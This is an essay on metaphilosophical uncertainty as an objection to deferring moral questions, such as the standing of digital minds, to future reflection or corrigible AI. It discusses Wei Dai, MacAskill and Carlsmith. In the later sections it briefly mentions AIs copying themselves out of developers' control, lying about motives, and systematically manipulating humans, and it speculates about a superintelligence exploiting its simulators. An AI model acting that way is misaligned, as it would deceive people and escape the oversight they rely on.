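# Metaphilosophical uncertainty as an objection to leaving moral questions to future reflection

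## What it means to defer moral questions, and what metaphilosophy is

Many plans for advanced AI defer hard moral questions, which means leaving them open now and arranging for people or AI systems to answer them later through reflection. One such question is how much the interests of digital minds count. A digital mind is a program with experiences or preferences of its own, if such a program is possible. Programs are easy to copy, so if each copy counts as much as a person, digital minds could come to outweigh humans in almost any moral calculation. If they count for nothing, any sacrifice made for their sake is wasted.

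There are three main ways to defer moral questions. Engineers could build an AI that works out what people would want if they knew more, thought better and had reflected further (their extrapolated volition), and then acts on it. Or humanity could hold a long reflection, in which it first makes itself safe and then takes as long as it needs, perhaps thousands of years, to settle its moral questions before doing anything irreversible. The least demanding plan is to build an obedient AI and let its users decide later how to treat digital minds.

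Wei Dai, a computer engineer who worked on cryptography before he turned to AI safety, listed five routes to a good future in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019), including a close variant of each of the three. He doubts that any of them is safe to rely on. Deferral works only if whoever does the reflecting has philosophical competence, the ability to reach good answers to questions that have no established method of solution. Dai and others object that nobody can yet say what it means to do philosophy correctly. They call this problem metaphilosophical uncertainty, which means not knowing which ways of doing philosophy lead to right answers, or whether any do.

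### Why deferral attracts people

Disagreement is the most obvious reason to defer moral questions, since people who cannot agree on an answer may still agree on a procedure for finding one. Whoever programs an answer about digital minds into a powerful AI imposes it on everyone who disagrees, and philosophers do not agree on the general theory from which an answer should follow. Dai (2026), in *The Long (Self-)Correction*, complains that humanity has no workable moral framework because consequentialism, which judges acts by their outcomes, deontology, which judges them by duties, and virtue ethics, which looks to character, all have serious problems.

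Past moral error is another reason to defer. Earlier societies defended slavery with a good conscience, and it would be surprising if the present generation were the first to get everything right. Toby Ord, the philosopher whose book *The Precipice* made the case for a long reflection, took a hopeful view of this history in a reply to Dai's essay. He argued that a very messy process of philosophy, politics, civil society and religion has brought dramatic moral improvement over thousands of years, and that humanity should let it continue. But this apparent improvement may not show that the process is a good one, because people who judge past values by their own will find that history has moved toward their values either way.

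People fear that AI could fix today's values permanently. A society can usually correct a moral mistake later, but an AI strong enough to enforce one set of values everywhere could make the mistake last. One reader of *The Long (Self-)Correction* suggested a commitment not to stray far from what humanity values as of 2026, but noted that past civilizations with the same idea would probably have locked in the worship of God and the obedience of wives to their husbands. The same reader imagined people who feel certain that they value happiness and send out probes to turn the universe into matter that does nothing but feel pleasure. They would have realized later that they wanted something else, had they not been turned into that matter themselves.

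All three are reasons to keep a question open, but none guarantees that the later answer will be better. The objection is based on this gap.

### Two uses of the word "metaphilosophy"

Academic philosophers use the word "metaphilosophy" broadly. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaphilosophy* defines it as the study of the nature of philosophy, covering what philosophy is, what its point is or should be, and how one should do it. Morris Lazerowitz, who claimed to have invented the English word in 1940, defined it in much the same way. Philosophers disagree about how metaphilosophy relates to philosophy. Timothy Williamson treats thinking about philosophy as more philosophy, and he avoids the word "metaphilosophy" because it suggests looking down on the discipline from above. A rival view, which the encyclopedia links to Nicholas Rescher, holds that metaphilosophy relates to philosophy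 as philosophy relates to the things it studies.

Metaphilosophy is a small subject, and Cath warns in *Metaphilosophy*, an encyclopedia article on the methods of analytic philosophy, that it is not clearly demarcated in the way that the theory of knowledge is. But a person can have a metaphilosophy without working on it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, anyone who adopts a philosophical method thereby deems it at least passable. The same applies to deferral. Someone who proposes that humanity should think about digital minds for a thousand years and then act has already assumed that long thought, under the right conditions, tends to lead to right answers.

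Dai uses "metaphilosophy" in a narrower and more practical sense. In *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* (2010) he explained the term with three questions: what philosophy is, how people practice it, and how they should program an AI to do it. An academic metaphilosopher may conclude that philosophy is a kind of therapy, or a contribution to political emancipation, and need not expect ever to settle the subject. Dai wants to "solve" metaphilosophy, by which he means understanding philosophical reasoning as well as people now understand mathematical reasoning. This is a high standard, because mathematicians can define a proof exactly enough for a computer to check one line by line, while nobody can write a program that checks an argument about the moral standing of digital minds.

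A commenter on Dai's *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019) doubted that anyone could know they had solved metaphilosophy. Dai answered that he imagined people understanding what they are doing, or should be doing, when they do philosophy, at least as well as they now understand what doing mathematics or science consists of. He admits that this standard is vague for science, since the current understanding of science has problems too.

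Dai comes close to Williamson in granting that solving metaphilosophy is itself a philosophical problem. People who lack a reliable method for philosophy therefore also lack a reliable way to find one, and Dai infers that AI systems that are poor at philosophy would probably be little help in finding it.

### Terms from metaethics and from AI alignment

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true independently of anyone's attitudes. On this view, everyone on Earth could agree that digital minds have no moral importance and still be wrong. Dancy (2011) writes in *Moral realism* that people cannot make an action right by agreeing that it is, just as they cannot make a bomb safe by agreeing that it is. He adds that even careful and honest thought does not guarantee the right answer. A realist who defers a moral question therefore risks getting a false answer even if the process of reflection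 goes smoothly.

Moral anti-realists deny that there are moral truths independent of attitudes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* groups several positions under this heading. Noncognitivists think that moral judgments are not attempts to state truths, so "it is wrong to delete a digital mind" works rather like a cry of disapproval. Error theorists think that moral judgments are attempts to state truths but always fail, just as an atheist thinks that the claim that God loves us is false. Others accept that there are moral facts but think that these facts depend on people. The encyclopedia illustrates this dependence with a diamond, which is made of carbon whatever anyone thinks but is worth $1,000 only because people value it at that price.

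The encyclopedia places constructivists in this last group. They hold that moral truths are the results of some procedure of reasoning or choice. In a Humean version, named after David Hume, the procedure starts from the attitudes a particular person happens to have. Whether Ana ought to care about digital minds then depends on what her own concerns would commit her to if she thought them through suitably. An anti-realist who commented on Dai's 2026 essay said he was sympathetic to this view. He would use "true values" to mean the values he reaches through a process of reflection he endorses, and he thinks he may decide for himself whatever that process leaves unspecified.

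Moral anti-realism differs from moral skepticism. What a diamond is worth depends on people's attitudes, but we can still know it. Likewise, someone who thinks moral facts depend on attitudes can believe in moral knowledge and moral mistakes. Moral realism is also separate from realism about philosophy, the view that some ways of doing philosophy are correct regardless of who endorses them. Someone could deny that there is any attitude-independent fact about what digital minds deserve, and still insist that an argument that assumes its own conclusion is bad no matter who endorses it.

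Philosophers do have a working method in ethics, reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust general principles and judgments about cases until the two fit together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes it as the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. Knight (2017), in *Reflective Equilibrium*, gives the example of a person who is considering the principle that lying is always wrong but judges that a certain lie would not be. The person has to revise the principle, the judgment, or both. With digital minds, the principle might be that equal suffering counts equally in any kind of body, and the conflicting judgment might be that a million copies of one program should not outvote a town. Reflective equilibrium does not by itself determine which to revise.

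In AI research, an AI has intent alignment if it tries to do what its user or overseer wants it to do. If its user asks it to cut a data center's electricity bill, and would happily shut down servers that run digital minds to do so, the AI will shut them down. Corrigibility is an AI's disposition to accept correction, oversight and shutdown by its overseers. If the user tells a corrigible AI to stop halfway through the job, it stops, even if it had calculated that finishing was best. Neither property requires the AI or the user to have a sound view of what those digital minds are owed.

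### How the objection developed

Dai published *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* on LessWrong, a forum for discussion of rationality and AI. In 2010, people there were discussing the goal of "Friendly AI", an AI whose aims would be good for humanity. Dai thought that reaching this goal would require them to solve either metaphilosophy or most of the open problems in philosophy within decades. He was not optimistic about either, but metaphilosophy seemed slightly easier to him, or at least fewer people had tried it.

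Most of the post is about why humans can do philosophy at all. Dai's evidence that they can is the development of probability and decision theory. People began with no concept of probability, studied gambles and expected value, and then arrived at subjective probability, Bayesian updating (the rule for revising beliefs on new evidence) and the maximization of expected utility. Lately some have come to suspect that even these ideas are wrong or incomplete. This ability is puzzling because evolution selects for what helps at the time, and it is hard to see what foragers or early farmers would have gained from being able to question the foundations of probability.

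A mind can also be highly intelligent without this ability. Dai's example is an agent that maximizes expected utility and starts from the "universal prior", which spreads initial probability over all the hypotheses that a computer program can express and favors the shorter programs. He claims that such an agent could never realize that its prior was wrong. One way to see why is to look at Bayes' rule, by which the probability of a hypothesis *h* after evidence *e* is

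P(*h* | *e*) = P(*h*) × P(*e* | *h*) / P(*e*).

If no program can express *h*, then P(*h*) is zero, and the product is zero for any evidence to which the agent gave a nonzero probability. Humans came to suspect that the agent's list of hypotheses was too short, but the agent has no way to suspect this, even if it predicts the world very well.

Dai offered three possible explanations for human philosophical ability and did not know how to choose between them. The ability may be nearly universal among possible minds, with utility maximizers as rare exceptions. Evolution may have produced it as a side effect of selecting for something else. Or it may be rare, and humans were lucky to have it. Which explanation is right matters a great deal for anyone who hopes to hand moral questions to AI. If the ability is nearly universal, AI systems will probably have it without special effort. If it was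 a side effect, whether they have it depends largely on whether AI training happens to select for the same thing. If it is rare and humans were lucky, there is no reason to expect it in a machine unless somebody puts it there, and nobody knows how to do that.

Several commenters thought the premise too generous to philosophy. One agreed that sciences have grown out of philosophy but asked how many had done so in the last 30, 100 or 150 years. Another answered that none had in the last 30, and that there was a decent case for none in the last 150. Others brought up psychology; mathematical logic, which by one account had finished separating by about 1930; and the modal logics that Saul Kripke gave a firm basis around 1960 and that computer scientists now use. Dai's puzzle remains either way, since it requires only a little progress. But if moral questions will need answers soon, the slow pace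 the skeptics describe is a problem for deferring them.

The post raises a second puzzle that has shaped the argument about realism ever since. If the universal prior is wrong, it seems to be objectively wrong, and a mind that cannot see this seems defective. Ethics does not seem objective in this way, and Dai thought it was hard to do better than to identify morality with a vast computation peculiar to human minds. Yet both subjects are about what one ought to do. He did not know how to explain the difference, or how to tell whether the intuition behind it was correct.

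In February 2019 Dai turned these puzzles into an argument about risk. In *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, he claims that a good long-term future depends on many philosophical questions that people find hard, and concludes that every route to such a future that he knows of could easily go wrong. In its companion, *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, he suggests that philosophy might be what people do when they have no established way to answer a question. One of his examples is whether the moral circle should include insects and reinforcement-learning algorithms (programs that learn from reward). Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, was most optimistic about corrigible AI with overseers who care about getting such questions right, but he was very uncertain and agreed that almost nobody was working on the problem.

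Dai wrote about that neglect in *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023). He had listened to every recent podcast on AI risk that he could find, and nobody had raised the issue. He also reported the positions of four people, mostly from private conversations and without names. One expected the first aligned AI to gain a big lead, quickly copy human minds into computers, and then defer to the copies on philosophical questions. Another had an unpublished idea for making AI philosophically competent but was too busy to discuss it. The other two took the problem seriously but spent most of their time on other things. Four people's views are weak evidence about a field, but they are consistent with the lack of discussion Dai found in the podcasts.

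A commenter on the same post suggested, more radically, that there may be no correct metaphilosophy, just as there are no correct preferences, and that people simply make things up from their priors and surroundings. Dai replied that he had considered this possibility too and wished more people would study it. Another reader thought that, if this were true, the work would be more urgent, because people would have to decide which ways of handling such questions they endorse before delegating those questions to agents smarter than themselves.

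Interest has grown since then, by the crude measure of forum links. The forum lists three posts from 2020 to 2022 that link to *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, and seven from 2025 and the first half of 2026, one of them by Dai. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, interviewed Dai in 2026 on whether people must solve metaphilosophy before they can trust AI systems with crucial questions about the long-run future. In another episode, Forethought discussed whether humans could tell that an AI had become superhuman at philosophy. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post for Forethought, the pseudonymous philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog is more hopeful about getting good philosophy out of AI, but grants that the biggest difficulty is that philosophical answers are generally unverifiable.

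Dai restated the objection in July 2026, in *The Long (Self-)Correction*, this time directing it at people who already favor caution. A pause in AI development leaves open what the pause is for, and Dai thinks humans are unsafe as builders and overseers of powerful AI. Talk of a long reflection suggests to him that people have mainly lacked time to think. He lists eight human flaws, including being bad at philosophy, not noticing this, and not understanding the nature of philosophy well enough to know how to fix it. His limited hope rests on the puzzle from 2010 that humans have somehow made progress on these failings over a very long period. If they preserve the environment in which this happened, the progress may continue. But without knowing why it happened, they can't be sure which parts of the environment to preserve.

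Ord replied that he saw the two ideas as parts of the same thing and endorsed both. He was very sympathetic to Dai's position but not fully convinced, partly because he did not quite know how to make "humans are bad at philosophy" into a meaningful statement. Calling humans bad at philosophy requires a standard of good philosophy, and Dai's complaint is that nobody yet understands philosophy well enough to supply one.

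## The argument from philosophical difficulty, step by step

Dai first made the 2019 argument in a comment on a list of reasons to care about AI safety. He had been pushing it for years, apparently without much success, since the list left it out, and he reposted the comment as *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*. He takes for granted that everything else about the AI goes well, and asks what could still go wrong. His argument has three premises:

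1. A good long-term future requires right answers to many philosophical questions that people find hard.
2. Only a few routes lead to those answers.
3. Each route is likely to fail somewhere.

Dai concludes that the target we have to hit with AI is even smaller than it would otherwise appear. This reasoning has a gap, because even if each of the five routes is likely to fail, it may still be quite likely that one succeeds, just as someone who applies for many jobs may well get one. To reach a gloomy conclusion, Dai also needs a reason to think that the routes would fail together.

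### What wrong answers could cost

People have lived with unsolved philosophical problems for thousands of years, so it isn't obvious that a good future depends on solving them. Dai can draw support here from *Better Futures* (2025), a series of essays by the philosopher William MacAskill about improving the futures in which humanity survives. MacAskill thinks humanity has a better than 80% chance of surviving this century. But he expects that, if we survive, the future will be less than 10% as good as the best one we could feasibly reach.

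The percentage has an exact meaning. MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse give extinction a value of 0 and the best feasible future a value of 1, where "best feasible" means at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A future *F* then has the value *p* if it is exactly as good as a gamble with a chance *p* of the best feasible future and extinction otherwise:

v(*F*) = *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*.

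So an estimate of 10% means that the future, if we survive, is only as good as a 10% chance of the best feasible future and a 90% chance of extinction. If the probability of survival is 0.8, making survival certain would add 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 to the expected value of the future. Making the future as good as possible if we survive would add 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, which is 36 times as much.

According to Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), which MacAskill wrote with Moorhouse, he had estimated in his book *What We Owe the Future* that if humanity survives, it will on average achieve under 1% of the value it could. Some of the essay's arguments moved him closer to 10%, and after more analysis he settled on 5% to 10%. This is one philosopher's judgment, and it has changed by a factor of at least five, so it shouldn't be treated as a measurement. Dai also can't attribute the whole shortfall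 to philosophical error, because the estimate also reflects Moorhouse and MacAskill's worries about people who learn what is right and don't care, groups that extort each other with threats, and power in too few hands.

A single philosophical mistake might ruin a future that is otherwise excellent. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, list many such mistakes. People might own digital minds as property and treat them much worse than they should. Or they might give digital minds the vote, after which a fast-growing digital majority would run everything. If human values matter in some special way, almost everything worthwhile would then be lost. People might also choose the wrong theory of rational decision, fail to take seriously the possibility that they live in a simulation, or mishandle the ethics of infinite value. Moorhouse and MacAskill don't say which answers are right,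 but they worry that often no option leads to a great outcome on most reasonable moral views.

They offer a toy model of how one flaw could remove most of the future's value. In the model, the value of the future is the product of *N* independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 0.5, but the expected value of the product is 2^(−*N*). With five factors, that is about 0.03, and even a future at the 75th percentile has a value of only 0.034. One of their examples has six factors: 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. The average is 0.78, but the product is only 0.02 because of the one low factor.

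The argument depends on multiplying the factors. If value were their average, the same future would score 0.78, and one philosophical mistake would be regrettable but not catastrophic. Multiplication is plausible for some pairs of factors. A galaxy full of the wrong kind of being is worth little to a total utilitarian (someone who wants the greatest sum of well-being), however large the galaxy. It is less plausible that every item on the list works this way, and since each extra factor halves the expected value, the result depends heavily on how many there are. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* calls it a major mistake to treat every factor as above zero, because we could easily produce a future with negative value. If anything, this criticism strengthens Dai's argument, since a wrong answer about which programs can suffer could then make the future worse than extinction.

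Dai had already argued for even higher stakes in *Beyond Astronomical Waste* (2018). "Astronomical waste" is the value lost when the universe's resources go unused, and Dai suggested that we might have far more than that to lose. If every mathematical structure exists, as the physicist Max Tegmark has proposed, then computers in much larger and richer universes probably run many simulations of ours. A superintelligence descended from us could search for these universes and work out how to affect what happens in them. It might exploit a flaw in the computer that runs us or in the psychology of its operators. Or the operators might let us out because they are kind or want someone to talk to.

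We could overlook the possibility of influencing a larger universe, miscalculate the expected value of doing so, misjudge the worth of the strange things that exist there, or choose a bad way to influence it. We could not test by experiment whether we had made any of these mistakes, and any of them might waste more value than our whole universe could hold. Dai therefore wants AI systems whose philosophical competence grows with their other abilities, so that they can correct their users' philosophical errors instead of deferring to them.

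This looks a lot like Pascal's mugging, a puzzle in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises a reward so enormous that its size seems to outweigh its tiny probability. Dai wasn't sure his argument was different. He thought a solution to the puzzle might also show that we shouldn't try to leave our simulation, although the analogy didn't seem tight to him. He recommended only that humanity get into a position to work out the right thing to do, not that anyone pay the mugger. That is a modest request, but the case for its urgency still rests on a very speculative reward. Readers who ignore such rewards can still accept the first premise because of digital minds.

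### Whether a fairly good future needs less philosophy

One commenter suggested to Dai that it might be hard or impossible to answer philosophical questions well enough for an optimal future, but not so hard to answer them well enough for a pretty good one. Dai granted "a significant chance that we could just get lucky". For example, it may be that nobody can influence larger universes, in which case we lose nothing by never understanding them. But he didn't think that people who want to minimize existential risk should rely on such luck. The commenter replied that by a pretty good future he meant something like human descendants living happy lives while missing out on the larger universes. He accepted the argument as a reason to put more effort into philosophy, but didn't think it showed that we are doomed without a great deal of philosophical progress.

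Moorhouse has some sympathy with this view. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, he warned that measuring futures as fractions of the best one makes a small fraction sound barren. Our own world without the pain might achieve only a tiny fraction of what is possible, but its joy, freedom and discovery would be real.

How much this objection weakens the first premise depends on how one values a future that is merely wonderful. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people at any time live happily, freely and at peace on an Earth restored to a natural paradise. If this is worth less than half as much as the best feasible future, then we should prefer a 60% chance of a near-best future and a 40% chance of extinction to the certainty of common-sense utopia. They admit this is not intuitively obvious. Someone might agree that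 the gamble is the better prospect but think it wrong to impose it on others. But someone who thinks the gamble is the worse prospect must value common-sense utopia at more than half of the maximum, and so has much less reason to worry about unanswered questions about infinite value or other universes.

Common-sense utopia still requires some hard philosophy. Moorhouse and MacAskill stipulate that non-biological beings suffer very little in it, so its inhabitants have either worked out which programs can suffer or been lucky. A civilization that runs trillions of suffering programs without realizing it doesn't have a pretty good future by most people's standards. The "good enough" objection reduces the number of questions we need to answer, but the moral standing of digital minds is still one of them.

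### What each of the five routes needs

Dai originally saw three ways for AI to go right on these questions. Others later came up with two more, which made him slightly more optimistic.

The most direct approach is for people to settle every important philosophical problem first and then build the answers into the AI. They would need a complete list of the problems, but Moorhouse and MacAskill name more than a dozen possible errors and expect their list to be very far from exhaustive. Some ideas on it are recent, such as acausal trade, in which two parties who can never communicate cooperate by reasoning about what the other would do. People would also have to finish before anyone builds a powerful AI, know that they had finished, and express the answers in a form a machine could apply to unforeseen cases.

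If people solved metaphilosophy instead, they could program their understanding of philosophical reasoning into an AI and let it answer the other questions. Dai thinks such an AI could tell good arguments from merely persuasive ones, and could eventually undo the damage the persuasive ones had done to its users' values. But metaphilosophy may be as hard as all the other problems together, and it might not have a solution that programmers could use. One commenter suspected that we will only ever be able to rule out bad answers, and will remain very uncertain about the rest.

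An AI could also learn philosophical reasoning from humans, or simulate humans and have them do the philosophy. Neither approach would require a theory of philosophy, just as children learn to speak without a theory of grammar. But the humans would have to be worth imitating, and the AI would have to learn what makes their arguments good rather than convincing. It would also have to apply this skill to questions its teachers never considered. Another commenter traced the whole problem to humans generalizing badly to unfamiliar situations, especially on moral questions. Simulated philosophers would face this problem if, for example, they worked on one question for ten thousand years.

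A long reflection would require everyone to stop technological progress after AI arrives but before anyone colonizes space. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect early settlers to capture essentially all the resources that will ever be available to us, so whoever leaves first could decide many moral questions for everybody else. Dai speaks of thousands or millions of years of reflection. He thinks it fairly likely that we will need at least a hundred, which he considers strategically much the same. Every government and company that could gain by defecting would have to hold back for that long. The people reflecting would have to reason well, and those in power would have to act on the results.

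Dai lists many conditions for corrigible AI to turn out well, even though it seems to be the least demanding approach. Some users must care about getting philosophy right. Their AIs must protect them and secure them a fair share of the universe until they have solved the philosophical problems. There must be enough of these users for the future to turn out mostly good, and everyone's ignorance of philosophy must not cause a disaster in the meantime. Dai particularly doubts that corrigible AIs would protect their users' values from corruption.

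### Why it matters whether the routes fail together

Dai doesn't give probabilities for any of this. The following numbers are an illustration, chosen for easy arithmetic and not as estimates. Suppose that each of the five routes needs four conditions to hold and that each condition has a probability of 0.6. A given route then works with a probability of 0.6⁴, or about 0.13, so each route is likely to fail, as the third premise says. But if all twenty conditions are independent, the probability that at least one route works is

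1 − (1 − 0.6⁴)⁵ ≈ 0.50.

Now suppose that two of the four conditions are the same for every route. Both of these must hold, and at least one route must also meet its own two conditions, so the probability falls to

0.6² × [1 − (1 − 0.6²)⁵] ≈ 0.32.

With three conditions in common, the chance of success is about 0.21. With all four in common, it is 0.13, and having five routes is no better than having one. Shared conditions also lower the chance of success when each condition is more probable. If each has a probability of 0.8, the chance of success is about 0.93 when all are independent and 0.64 when two are common to every route.

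So the argument depends on shared causes of failure. Dai names three that could each affect several routes: competitive pressure, the difficulty of coordination, and "human safety problems", his term for the ways people's own values and judgment can go wrong. Competition could push a company to release an AI before the philosophers have finished, to train it cheaply on whatever humans have written, or to break an agreement to stop and reflect. Poor human judgment is an even more general problem because every route relies on humans, whether to solve the philosophical problems, solve metaphilosophy, teach the AI, take part in the long reflection, or instruct corrigible AIs. If humans are too bad at philosophy to start any of these processes in the right direction, all five routes fail for the same reason.

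One route could still succeed where another fails. A long reflection could succeed with slower and weaker philosophical talent than a project that has to finish before a competitor does. One route can also help another, since people with a corrigible AI could use it to work on metaphilosophy. But some failures would close off the remaining routes. If developers program a wrong theory of well-being into an AI powerful enough to enforce it, nobody can try a long reflection afterward. Nobody has worked out how these effects balance, so for now the argument supports serious worry better than it supports any particular probability of failure.

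### Whether there are routes that nobody has listed

One commenter, a physicist, said that outside a mathematical proof, whenever someone claims there are only so many ways to do something, he suspects an argument from lack of imagination. Dai answered that he had listed only the ways he and others could think of. But he thought that if people work on a problem for some time and every plausible approach looks difficult, this is useful evidence that the problem is difficult.

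The physicist agreed, especially where the people who are stuck have solved similar problems before. Physicists who had succeeded with electromagnetism and the weak interaction tried to fit gravity into quantum theory in the 1950s and 1960s, and half a century later they had made very little progress. But the discussion also produced an opposing example, gauge theories, which include the quantum theory of electromagnetism. These theories seemed to have an unavoidable mathematical flaw known as the Landau pole, and Soviet physicists rejected the whole approach for years. The theory of electromagnetism went on to become the most precise in physics, although by this account it is still mathematically inconsistent. Philosophers' difficulties might also be real but possible to work around.

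Dai's list is almost certainly incomplete, since it had already grown from three routes to five. But extra routes help much less if they share conditions with the existing ones. In the illustration where each condition has a probability of 0.6, going from five routes to ten raises the chance of success from 50% to 75% if all the conditions are independent. If two conditions are common to all routes, the chance rises only from 32% to just under 36%, and adding more routes cannot raise it above 36%. A critic should therefore look for a route that avoids a condition all the others need.

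A commenter proposed that scientists take over the philosophical questions that matter to AI, since sciences have grown out of philosophy before. Neuroscience might explain what consciousness is, and evolutionary psychology might explain what morality is. Experiments can correct people who are bad at philosophy, so this approach would remove a condition that all five routes share. The commenter admitted that hypotheses in evolutionary psychology are far easier to invent than to test. Also, on most views of ethics, an evolutionary explanation of why we feel that it is wrong to delete a digital mind would not show whether it is wrong.

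Another suggestion was to avoid acting irreversibly on any philosophical answer, and to let different communities try different answers at different times. This would reduce the harm from bad philosophy, though the commenter accepted that it would mean giving up enormous opportunities. But everyone would have to refrain from irreversible acts, which brings back the problem of coordination.

Trade may be the best addition to the list. In the essay for Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that most people would converge on the right moral view and act on it, even under good conditions. They put more hope in a minority, perhaps as small as one person in a million, who find the right view and bargain with everyone else. If most people want a common-sense utopia and a few are total utilitarians, the majority could have the Milky Way and the minority all the other galaxies, and each group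 would get almost everything it wanted. A minority that cares about digital minds could also pay an indifferent majority to treat them well, provided that the majority would give up little by doing so.

Trade resembles Dai's fair share for users who care about philosophy, but it also lets those users improve what happens outside their share. It doesn't require most people to be good at philosophy, but the minority still has to be right. Trade works badly between groups that want to use all the same resources in incompatible ways. Threats are another danger, since someone who doesn't care about digital minds could threaten to torture them to extort resources from someone who does.

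### Whether it is enough to take the next few steps well

In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), Joe Carlsmith accepts most of the first premise but rejects the pessimism that Dai draws from it. Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but was writing only for himself, agrees that a good future probably needs right answers about consciousness, decision theory and which beings matter morally. But he denies that we need those answers now, or that we must "meta-solve" the questions, which means being confident about what procedure would answer them. He thinks we need to take the next few steps well without knowing the whole path or where it leads, and that this has always been our situation. He also thinks some people who write about AI alignment have confused making AI safe with guaranteeing in advance that the whole future will be good.

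He gives several reasons to think that the next steps require only modest philosophy. An AI doesn't need a sophisticated theory to see that it shouldn't kill everyone, copy itself out of its developers' control or lie about its motives. A well-behaved AI that is unsure about a philosophical question can often ask humans. The features that make a case hard may also make it matter less. For example, someone who values life needn't care much whether a self-replicating pattern in a computer program counts as alive. And people make philosophical mistakes all the time, some of them harmful, but a mistake is an existential catastrophe only if it puts us on the wrong path more permanently.

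MacAskill has a similar attitude, despite his low estimate of the future's value. He wants humanity to reach "viatopia", a state from which it can guide itself toward near-best outcomes, whatever they turn out to be, rather than commit today to a picture of the ideal society. In such a state, existential risk would be very low, many moral views could flourish, and people would make major decisions through thoughtful, reflective processes. Someone can therefore agree with Dai about how much is at stake and still think the sensible response is to keep options open.

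But recognizing a good next step or a thoughtful process takes some philosophical competence, and Carlsmith describes steps for which our present understanding may be too poor. His main example is manipulation. He thinks we would plausibly regard a future in which AIs systematically manipulate humans as an existential catastrophe, but we have no well-developed account of which kinds of influence count as manipulation. Brainwashing obviously does, but emotional rhetoric is less clear. An AI that can predict people's reactions far better than any parent, teacher or advertiser will face cases unlike any humans have had to judge.

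Asking the humans may not help. They might not understand the case, or there might not be time. The AI might also know that they will say yes if it describes the situation one way and no if it describes it another way, so it has to decide what counts as manipulation before it can ask. Carlsmith has similar concerns about decisions that people may find hard to reverse, such as the rules for colonizing space, and about AIs that use a bad decision theory in a conflict or negotiation.

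These are all cases in which a lack of philosophical knowledge causes a disaster in the meantime, which is what Dai said must not happen if corrigible AI is to work. Carlsmith and Dai disagree mainly about how common such cases are and whether we can put them off. Carlsmith hopes we can put many of them off by first building AIs that merely behave themselves and then using them to help with the subtler philosophy. But he worries that we can't put off the question of manipulation, because the AIs that help with this research will probably already be able to manipulate the people they are helping.

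## Accounts of what philosophical reasoning is

Carlsmith hopes well-behaved AIs will help with the subtler philosophy, and for that people need some idea of what philosophical work consists of. *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* gives several descriptions of it, which Dai treats as overlapping views of one activity rather than as competing theories. He starts from questions with no established method of solution.

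### From confusion to endless debate

Dai suggests that when people lack a method for a question, it is often because the question comes from outside the range of situations in which they learned to think. Nobody has a practiced response, for example, to a mind that can run a million copies of itself. Dai's own examples include a thought experiment that asks whether it is worse for one person to be tortured for fifty years or for an unimaginably large number of people each to get a speck of dust in the eye. People facing such a case sometimes notice that they are confused and don't simply apply their old habits. Philosophical reasoning may then let them extend their views in a principled way.

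A commenter on the post had a simpler explanation of this confusion. Suppose an agent that follows Bayes' rule flips a coin and gets 1,000 heads in a row, then one tail. If it began by treating every possible bias of the coin as equally likely, the tail makes its estimate of the bias about 40% less precise. The agent should then bet less confidently and explore, and a feeling of confusion could prompt it to do so. This plausibly explains why evolution would produce the feeling. But the agent only has to shift probability among biases it considered from the start, while someone puzzled by the dust specks may have no such list of possibilities.

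Dai also suspects that philosophy is a completely general but painfully slow way of solving problems. His only argument that it is general is that he sees no reason to doubt it. He has better evidence that it is slow, since people have worked on some philosophical problems for thousands of years without a final answer. Because it is slow, it makes sense to use it to find faster methods. People did this when they worked out how to do science in general, instead of settling each scientific question by philosophical argument. They did the same with logic and decision theory, and Dai would like them to do it with philosophy itself.

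If philosophy can solve every problem in some very large class, doing philosophy must be at least as hard as the hardest problem in that class. A commenter objected that philosophers only have to find the methods and can leave the hardest problems to whoever uses them. This fairly describes how philosophy helped science, but it is less reassuring about moral questions, because philosophers have not yet produced a method for answering them that others could use.

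Dai calls philosophy in some sense the opposite of mathematics. A mathematician can end a dispute by producing a proof. In symbols, the claim stands if

∃*p*: *p* is a valid proof of the claim,

and anyone with enough patience can check *p*. In practice it may take another round or two to find flaws in the proof and repair them. A philosophical argument has to survive objections, and the replies to those objections have to survive further objections:

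∃*a*₁ ∀*b*₁ ∃*a*₂ ∀*b*₂ …

This means that there is an argument for which every objection has a reply, every further objection has another reply, and so on. Dai thinks there may be no fixed number of rounds of objection and reply that would settle all philosophical problems.

One commenter traced the difference between philosophy and mathematics to the individual steps of an argument. Each step of a proof follows from axioms by accepted rules, so checking it takes a small and predictable effort. A philosopher might argue that two identical programs running side by side have only one experience between them, and therefore that a million copies count as one mind. An opponent can reject the step from "identical" to "one experience", and others can reject the opponent's reasons. Philosophers can still make progress if they are good at predicting which arguments will hold up, but they never get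 the certainty of a checked proof. The commenter allowed that philosophy might rest on axioms that nobody has had the computing power to find, and that finding them would make philosophy a part of mathematics.

### A machine that can revise its answer

In his most precise comparison, Dai likens philosophical reasoning to a General Turing Machine. A Turing machine is an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a fixed table of rules. Usually, people wait for it to halt and then read the answer. The General Turing Machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, can revise output it has already written and never has to halt.

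Such a machine solves a problem if it eventually stops revising its output and the final output is correct. Let *a*(*t*) be the output after *t* steps and *x* the correct answer. The machine solves the problem if there is some step *T* such that

*a*(*t*) = *x* for all *t* ≥ *T*.

The definition doesn't require anyone to know *T* or to have a way of calculating it.

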